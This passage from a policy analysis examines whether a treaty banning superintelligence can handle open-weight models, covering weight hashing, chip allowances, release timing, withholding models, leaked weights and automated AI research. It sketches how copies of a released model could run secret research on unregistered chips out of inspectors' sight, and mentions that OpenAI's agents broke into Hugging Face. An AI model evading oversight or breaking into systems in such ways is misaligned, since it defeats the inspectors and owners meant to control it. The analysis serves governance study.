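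Released models may be easier to check because ordinary use leaves their weights unchanged. A site that said it was only running GLM-5.2 could let inspectors calculate a hash of the weights loaded on its chips and compare it with the registered one. A different hash would show that the site was running an altered model. The authority would have to register each compressed version and each version that customers had lawfully fine-tuned, but inspectors would not have to read anything that users wrote.

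For now, inspectors have to do these checks in person. MIRI suggests that chips could run agreed code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that can prove what it ran. It also warns that indirect monitoring is hard to secure against someone determined to cheat. Scher and colleagues think it will take two to five years to develop chips secure enough for remote checks. Until then, the draft would require the owner to switch off a site's chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

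### Running a model on sixteen chips

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the chips' memory. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026, takes up 744 GB at 8 bits per weight. The sixteen H100s allowed without supervision hold 1,280 GB, so the model fits with more than 500 GB left for the text that users are working on.

Quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, makes the model smaller still. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so the software groups the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. For example, a block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.98 and −0.31 and have a scale of 0.14. The software divides each weight by 0.14, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores 1, −4, 7 and −2. When the model runs, the software multiplies these by 0.14 and gets 0.14, −0.56, 0.98 and −0.28. Three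 of the four weights are now slightly off, but such errors partly cancel out across billions of weights, and a good 4-bit version usually performs nearly as well as the original.

At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about 372 GB and fits on five H100s with a little room left over. Sivesind's claim that anyone can run the model on consumer-grade hardware is somewhat exaggerated, because a top gaming card has 32 GB of memory and the 4-bit version would need a dozen such cards. However, in 2025 Apple began selling a desktop with up to 512 GB, which can hold the 4-bit version but generates text slowly.

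Simple rounding involves no search or learning, so it probably isn't a training run under the draft. Some methods train the weights further to reduce rounding errors, and these do count as training runs.

The allowance also counts computing speed and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB, so it fits on 16 H200s, which hold 2,256 GB, but not on 16 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, is much slower at arithmetic but has 96 GB. An owner could have 107 H20s, with more than 10,000 GB in total, before reaching 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues count operations because those matter most in training. That makes sense for a limit on training, but a limit on running models would have to count memory as well.

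Lowering the allowance to eight H100s would not change much. Eight chips have 640 GB of memory, which is too little for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits but more than enough for the 4-bit version. The limit would have to be four chips, with 320 GB, to exclude that version too. Even then, people could run a distilled model with 32 billion weights on a single gaming card.

### What governments can still limit

A government that cannot stop people from running GLM-5.2 can still limit how many copies they run at once. The model needs about 80 billion operations per token, so 16 H100s could in theory generate about 200,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower, because the chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of the theoretical rate, 16 chips could support 400 agents that each produced 50 tokens a second.

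That is a lot of agents for a criminal group, but not for a research programme. The 2,000 agents that rewrote a coding tool with GLM-5.3 used more than 200 billion tokens in two weeks. At 20,000 tokens a second, 16 H100s would need almost four months to process that many, assuming every token took the same amount of computation. A site with 10,000 H100s could process them in under five hours. Controlling large clusters would therefore restrict uses that need thousands of copies of a model, such as attacking many companies at once or running AI research at scale.

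Limits on running the models would matter more if the best results depended on longer reasoning. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that rapid growth in the computation used to answer questions would somewhat reduce the importance of open-weight models. Someone with the weights but few chips could not get the best results from them.

Cloud hosting is the easiest part to regulate. A company that serves a large model to many customers needs more than 16 chips, so under the draft it would operate from a declared site. The law could require hosts to refuse models adapted for weapons, check the identity of their largest customers and record how much computing each customer uses, which hosts already measure for billing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists similar measures against hidden large-scale use, including audits, liability for hosting companies and chips that allow only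 one running copy of a model.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unmonitored hardware. His evidence includes a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weak evidence about who would buy servers to avoid a hosting rule, because the survey was about public tools at work and counted suspicions as well as known cases. Most firms probably wouldn't spend $500,000 to avoid an identity check. They might if hosts could no longer offer the models at all, which is a good reason to keep lawful hosting available and reasonably cheap.

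Controls on chip sales are the slowest to take effect but could become the strongest. Under the draft, sales within the coalition would normally be allowed and tracked by the technical body, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. The coalition could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues require only "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales of loose chips above one H100-equivalent, because they expect few such chips to be missing after registration.

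Their own appendix gives reason to doubt this, estimating that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 groups of 16. Registering every data-centre chip by serial number when it is sold, which the draft mentions as a stricter option, therefore seems worthwhile. Registration would not find the chips already missing, but those will wear out or become outdated, and they would be hard for their owners to replace without leaving a record.

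### The privacy cost of going further

To stop people from running models on small clusters, a government would have to monitor private computers. It could look for heat or unusual electricity use, require software that reports what a machine is running, or search homes and offices. In the United States, the Constitution would restrict the first method. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at the house of a man they suspected of growing marijuana under lamps. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it collected detailed readings from household electricity meters. The court allowed the programme, partly because the city was not using the data to prosecute anyone.

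Heat and power readings would also flag the wrong people, because a small visual-effects studio or a cryptocurrency miner can use as much electricity as a pair of AI servers. The readings wouldn't detect a language model on a laptop, so a government that wanted to control small models would need reporting software on ordinary computers, and the people it was most worried about would remove that software.

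Scher and colleagues do not want to go this far. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They also say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than their limits on training, and give this as a reason to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. Scher makes the same point about AI research in his talk. If AI systems did most of that research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running them for that purpose, which he calls "a much harder problem".

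This is a fair argument for acting early, but it doesn't cover the case where a model that is already public turns out to be too dangerous to run. A government could then order hosts to stop serving the model, restrict chip sales further and lower the allowance. Those steps would reduce the number of copies in use, but they would not stop somebody with a few unregistered servers from running one.

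At declared sites, how much privacy users lose depends on what inspectors collect. Inspectors can count chips and measure how heavily they are used without learning anything about the users. A hash of the weights adds only which model is running. Reading prompts and answers is much more intrusive, because a hospital's prompts contain patients' records and a law firm's contain its clients' secrets. Developers of closed models already scan some conversations for signs of weapons work, but their customers can take sensitive material elsewhere. If a treaty required the same scanning at every declared site, those customers could turn only to small private clusters. For the models now in circulation, a treaty's drafters could reasonably limit inspectors to chip counts, usage totals and hashes, and require a court order before anyone reads what users wrote.

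## Dealing with new releases before and after a ban

GLM-5.3's weights came out only eleven weeks after GLM-5.2 was released. If governments spent a year negotiating a ban, developers could publish several stronger models before anyone signed. Drafters therefore need a rule for releases during the talks. They also need one for releases after the ban, because a company could still publish the weights of a closed model it had finished beforehand.

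### The rush before a cut-off date

A developer that expects publishing open-weight models to become illegal has to publish soon or lose the chance. A release before the ban would also be more valuable than usual, because the last good model released could keep its users for years.

Companies already think about releasing models before their rivals do. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a language model for home computers "before Stability or someone else does". He argued in the email, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit and which Willison (2026) quotes, that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. OpenAI then released no open-weight language model until August 2025, so the email is evidence only of a motive to rush.

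Nuclear testing provides a real example of a rush before a deadline. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. American scientists then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in about seven weeks, finishing just before the deadline.

A company with one of the best closed models would have less reason to hurry to publish its weights before a ban. The ban would protect it from stronger competitors, so it could sell access for years, and it would lose much of that income if it published the weights. The rush would come mainly from developers just behind the leaders, and those developers' models set the baseline.

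Drafters can weaken the incentive to rush out models before a ban by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed when they announce it. Similarly, finance ministries often apply tax changes from the day they announce them. A treaty could exempt only models that were public when the talks opened. People would still have copies of later models, but companies could not lawfully host them or build products on them, so most developers would gain little by hurrying. The rule would not deter someone who wanted the weights public on principle.

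### A freeze, a test or a delay

An immediate freeze would forbid anyone from publishing new weights during the talks. Investigators could check compliance by watching the main hosting sites. If everyone obeyed, the baseline would rise only through work on models already released. But China would have to join, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. A freeze would also stop harmless releases, such as a small translation model. Drafters could exempt any model that does no better than those already public, but someone would have to test each model to see if it qualifies.

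Tse and colleagues propose a test that sorts models into three zones before release. Developers would publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red ones. Evaluators would test each model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Open models would face stricter limits than closed models with the same abilities, because a developer cannot intervene after releasing an open model.

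Z.ai helped write this framework, but no company has to follow it. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A binding test would need an outside authority with the power to block a release.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than offering a closed model does. That may be reasonable for a developer choosing how to release a product, but a test that served a ban on superintelligence should also cover AI research. The test should compare every new model with those that were public when the talks opened, not with the latest release. Otherwise, a series of releases could pass one by one, each adding only a little.

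A compulsory delay would let developers offer a new model as a service immediately but make them wait before publishing its weights. In normal times, this only postpones the rise in the capability of openly available models. While a ban is being negotiated, however, the delay could become permanent for some models. With a six-month delay, the weights of models released in the six months before the ban took effect would still be unpublished, and the ban could prohibit their publication.

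During the talks, the most practical choice seems to be a delay of this kind for any model that beats the fixed baseline, with testing done during the wait. This would restrict Chinese companies less than a freeze, since they could still sell access to their new models. Once the ban was in force, no one could publish weights that were not already public without the authority's approval. This rule has to cover the closed models that companies may keep using. Otherwise a bankrupt developer's creditors could sell its best model to someone who then published it, and the baseline would jump without any new training.

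### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a short, voluntary version of such a delay with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights in August 2026, two weeks after it announced the model. In between, it first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, as Axios reported, and then opened the model to more users. The company presented the release as helpful to defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity.

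Even during the delay, customers could use the model through a subscription or a paid service, both listed in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article written before the weights came out. By then Z.ai had also published the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version.

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman also describes organisations that know they have to improve their security faster than ever before. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. But it had signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July, so it does not oppose publishing weights in general.

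Z.ai went ahead and released GLM-5.3 on schedule. Its model card on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

### Whom withholding delays

Whether Z.ai should have waited longer depends on who would have got similar abilities elsewhere in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this question mathematically and compares four policies for a finished AI model: keeping it closed, giving it to chosen defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with very few.

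Three groups might use the model: sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, defenders such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and opportunistic attackers. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders can look for a substitute, which could be a rival's release, stolen weights or a model distilled from a closed one. Defenders often have fewer ways to get one than sophisticated attackers do. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain.

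Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, and independently of the others. The chance that it has one after *t* years is then

1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After a year of withholding, an attacker has a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Publishing at the start would have raised both to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. An opportunistic attacker with almost no chance of finding a substitute would have gained nearly 100.

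The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Even then, publishing may still be worse, because it also helps opportunistic attackers, the developer cannot undo it, and a model may be far more useful for attack than for defence. When defenders find substitutes faster, the difference in speed can favour withholding. If λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publishing adds 82 points for attackers after a year and 22 for defenders.

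In Commey's example, the best policy is to give defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else, and publishing it immediately with safeguards is a close second. Commey made up the example's values for illustration and warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs. Publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. When Commey widened the ranges, keeping the model closed came first in 32.3 percent of cases. These shares depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities.

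The formula for a head start is more useful to a drafter. Suppose defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years. The chance that a defender is ready before the weights come out, and before a sophisticated attacker has a substitute, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's example sets μ at 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy a defence. With that value and the attackers' λ of 0.95, a defender would have a 9 percent chance of being ready in time given Z.ai's two weeks, and a 60 percent chance given six months. The lag itself gives companies with access to the best closed models a longer head start, and AISI urges them to use that time before similar hacking skills become available without the same safeguards.

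A developer that withholds a model limits access only while nobody else offers a similar one. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a replication that August, so OpenAI's caution delayed public access by about six months. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, people who wanted a general-purpose model could have used Kimi K3, which scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index, but people who wanted to build exploits would have had nothing as good.

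A ban would make restraint more effective because it would close off some of the routes to a substitute. In Commey's model, the rates for independent routes add up. Suppose 0.60 of the attackers' rate of 0.95 a year comes from other developers' new releases, and 0.35 from theft, distillation and everything else. If a treaty stopped those releases, the average wait for a substitute would rise from about one year to nearly three, and the chance of having one within a year would fall from 61 to 30 percent. The split is invented, but it shows why we can't use evidence that withholding achieves little today to judge how it would work under a ban.

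Commey's model also values one release at a time and does not count the help that a published AI model gives to people building the next one, an omission that matters a great deal here. The cost of a catastrophe is an input, so anyone who expects a large one can enter a figure high enough to make withholding the better choice.

### What Beijing and Washington are doing

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The talks covered both closed and more open models, including some not yet released. Two sources said any limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing for basic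 open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and, for the most sensitive models, a bar on public release or a restriction to domestic use.

Chinese companies have continued to publish models since the report, releasing Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Commey notes that the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, also in July, endorsed responsible international open-source communities. In guidance issued in September, a Chinese standards committee asked developers to disclose risks and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues. The discussions have evidently not ended the export of leading open-weight models, but they suggest that Beijing might consider limiting releases for its own security reasons. A treaty could build on the experts' proposal.

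American officials want fewer companies to use Chinese open-weight models and more to use American ones. After Kimi K3 appeared, they discussed procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models without an outright ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By November they were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

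Congress has been considering help for American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, dated 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026), would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to their use. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, including their safeguards and any help they give with weapons. The bill is at an early stage, having passed a House subcommittee on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The assessments could provide some of the testing that a ban needs, but the rest of the bill would encourage releases that raise the baseline.

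Controls on chips might do more to slow new releases. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described a planned rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. The final version took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in other countries.

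Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so its major releases are now about six months apart. If that gap doubled, Moonshot would make two major releases during two years of negotiations instead of four. But the company may keep some of its access, and as Commey points out, chip controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

### The case for continued release

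More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They argue that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The US order that cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 in June makes this a serious point. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes further and argues that an AI can truly be its user's property only if the weights are open. Supporters of a ban can reply that people would keep this independence with the models they already have. They would lose future improvements, but so would customers of closed models.

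The signatories also expect competition to lower prices and spread the benefits of AI. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when good models are free, although that does not make the argument wrong. They warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. This objection is strong against a freeze in one country but much weaker against a treaty that includes China.

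The research benefits of open weights are harder to replace under a ban. Tse and colleagues explain that some work on how models function requires direct access to the weights, and that outsiders can use open weights to check a developer's claims. Researchers could keep studying the models already in circulation, but the strongest closed models might behave differently. A treaty could require companies to give independent researchers secure access to those closed models, since each company could otherwise choose who scrutinizes its work.

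The argument about defence is the most disputed. The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports them. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often closed models refuse legitimate security work, and suggests two alternatives to publication. Emergency teams could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or closed providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they check.

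*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that withholding a model from criminals works only if the model is closed, since anyone can download an open one anonymously. Before Kimi K3 came out, Lawfare judged that open-weight models were already speeding up expert attackers' work, though the models could not run a whole campaign by themselves. Defenders also have an extra step, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. More capable releases could therefore help both sides and still leave hospitals and small banks that patch slowly worse off.

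### Stolen and leaked weights

Closed weights can also join the baseline without their developer's consent. This happens when somebody posts them online, as with the first LLaMA, but not when a foreign intelligence service steals them and keeps them secret, since only that service gains. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu, and the head of Mistral, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. Staged release carries the same risk whenever partners receive the weights, so partners should use the model on the developer's servers instead.

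A ban would make theft more attractive, because a stolen model would no longer be out of date within a year. It would also make a leak more damaging, because the best closed models would be stronger than anything the public had. In Commey's model, when the expected losses from failures such as a break-in are high, keeping an AI model closed is the best policy about half as often as when they are low.

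Chinese officials have discussed making leaks and theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. But punishment cannot undo a leak or theft, so a treaty should also set security standards for every site that holds closed weights. For example, inspectors could require a limit on outgoing traffic, since a server that answers questions in text sends out very little data. At 10 megabits a second, copying a 744 GB model would take almost seven days.

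## Judging whether a ban can still prevent superintelligence

Many supporters of a ban accept that nobody can recall the weights of a widely copied model, and that people who hold a copy can improve it on hardware no inspector knows about. Opponents can use these facts to make a strong argument that a ban would stop only the companies and governments that obey it. The most powerful AI would then end up with people who ignore the law, because they would keep improving the models they have.

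### Who makes this argument

Published versions of the argument usually contain only part of it. Gomes comes closest to the whole. He warns about unmonitored hardware and adds that no single country is likely to succeed in containing models that people everywhere can copy. But he objects only to restrictions that offer no supervised alternative, and the chip controls he favours would also help a ban's inspectors.

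In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call a moratorium without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They also say that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid. But they are concerned with rival states' large secret projects, which need data centres whether or not anyone has published weights.

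In the LessWrong post *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that later safety improvements may not undo dangerous capabilities that are already public. Mcmurchie uses this point to argue for faster action, not against a ban.

The objection holds only if people could secretly improve a released model all the way to superintelligence, and none of these writers shows that they could. If secret improvement levels off before that point, people who ignore a ban will have a somewhat better version of GLM-5.3, and the ban will still have prevented superintelligence.

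### The reply

Supporters can answer that a ban only has to stop the remaining steps to superintelligence, which still take huge training runs or new research. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that governments can halt development at the leading companies without banning open-weight models, and points to a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The writer thinks current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to start improving themselves and cannot work unaided for long enough. The writer adds that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for that purpose. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, so has an interest in keeping them legal.

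The claim that a ban disarms only those who obey it also assumes that superintelligence is a weapon its owner could use. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating, and a coalition could threaten force against one that did not understand it. This argument depends on what leaders believe, and the page concedes that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push officials towards such gambles.

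The rest of the reply holds only as long as large advances need many chips and the released models cannot do the missing research themselves, and either condition could change.

### When accepting the baseline fails

Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run or could largely automate AI research. Once either kind of model exists, limits on training are no longer enough.

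A released model that was very good at AI research would be a less obvious danger than one that could design weapons. Somebody could run many copies of it on unregistered chips to look for training methods that need less computation, testing ideas in small runs that nobody has to report. A good enough method would let a run below the legal limit produce a model that used to need a run far above it. The new model would be a better researcher, and its owner could repeat the process. The draft treaty would make this research illegal, but inspectors would see little sign of it.

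Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. By the earlier rough estimate for GLM-5.2, 16 H100s could run about 400 agents, so 10,000 agents would need about 400 H100s. That is far more than the draft allows outside declared sites, but less than 1 percent of the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China.

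The copies would also need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5 (2^0.55). A secret group with a thousandth of a large laboratory's research compute would need about 285 times the laboratory's labour to keep pace (1,000 to the power 0.45/0.55). Nobody has tested the equation over such a wide range, so the exact number is unreliable. But if the equation is even roughly right, a shortage of chips would hold back even a group that had all the artificial researchers it wanted.

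### Automated research at Anthropic

The best evidence on automated research comes from closed models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. Its main finding, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

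The estimate uses an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli replies that when researchers get more done, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in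 proportion to its researchers' output, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50 percent. That would help anyone drafting a ban, because governments can limit experiments by limiting chips.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the redactions cover most of what METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster.

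Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. This assumes a lot about the code's quality, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### Choosing experiments

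Besides writing code, researchers must decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model makes these decisions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a small model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out and reported the result. Each run had 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and limits, and kept the best human attempt at each problem.

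Each model's score was its compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

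Other results in the study are less dramatic. The quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, regardless of how much computing the model used, and shows no acceleration. Every problem came with a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest human experts also did better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

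Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Many combined or modified published methods, but none contained a component that was missing from the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result doesn't show that AI cannot invent. The test may be too short to produce any inventions.

The design matters for enforcement because forty hours on an H100 at full speed is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the amount that would need a report under the draft treaty. Someone could do research on this scale in a spare room. However, leading developers run much larger experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the problems in their study may not represent that work.

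### A rough date for open-weight models

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, but left them out of the trend, which covers only models that were among the leaders when they came out. One way to guess when a downloadable model will match Opus 5.5 is to add the lags measured this year, four to eight months, to late September 2026, when Anthropic published the safety report for Opus 5.5. That gives a date between late January and late May 2027.

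The same method gives a rough estimate for September. If the multiplier doubles every three months, it grows 2.5-fold in four months and 6.3-fold in eight. The best open-weight model would then have had a multiplier of 0.4 to 0.9, putting it somewhat below the best human experts on these problems.

These dates could easily be wrong by many months, because the best-measured lags come from hacking tests. A program can check whether an attack worked, so developers can train for hacking cheaply and at scale. Research judgement is harder to score, and a company that has caught up on exploits may still be far behind in choosing experiments. Distillation from closed models could shorten the lag, though. danielms thinks the gap in research ability is probably widening, which is plausible if the leading companies' own models are speeding up their research.

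Matching Opus 5.5 would also not mean automating AI research. Anthropic's researchers have unreleased models and far more computing power than an ordinary user. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that AI-driven progress could sustain itself under fairly ordinary assumptions if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, it could do so only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

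In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027. With the same lag, a model with equivalent abilities would be downloadable in the spring or summer of 2028, unless someone stopped development first. The models released as of December 2026 probably don't meet Scher and colleagues' condition, but a drafter should not count on that remaining true through two years of talks.

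### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Even without automated research, a fixed limit on training lets through more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C* is

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*) / ln *r*.

Scher and colleagues assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reaching the same capability with 10²³ FLOP means a 40-fold reduction, which would take about 3.4 years (ln 40 / ln 3). Reaching it with 10²² FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, means a 400-fold reduction and would take about 5.5 years.

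R1 is already public, so the more worrying case is a model nobody has built yet. If a dangerous capability needed 10²⁷ FLOP today, it would fit under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models in about 6.3 years. The number of chips that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, by a factor of three each year, so 16 H100s would be as useful after three years as 432 are now.

The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's central estimate as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The same paper cites a separate estimate that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

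Newer estimates of the rate differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier using less training compute. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP the improvement may have been only 20-fold.

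| Basis of the estimate | Yearly reduction | From 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP | From 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny runs, 20-fold in ten years | 1.35-fold | 12 years | 20 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 6.3 years | 10.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.7-fold | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.3-fold | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
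| Direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

A ban would probably slow the rate of these gains, because researchers made them while the computing power available to them was growing quickly. If many methods only work well in large runs, people limited to small runs will also benefit less. But runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP are a million times smaller than those the draft would leave unreported, so the slowest row is too optimistic to use for planning.

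### Why MIRI would restrict research

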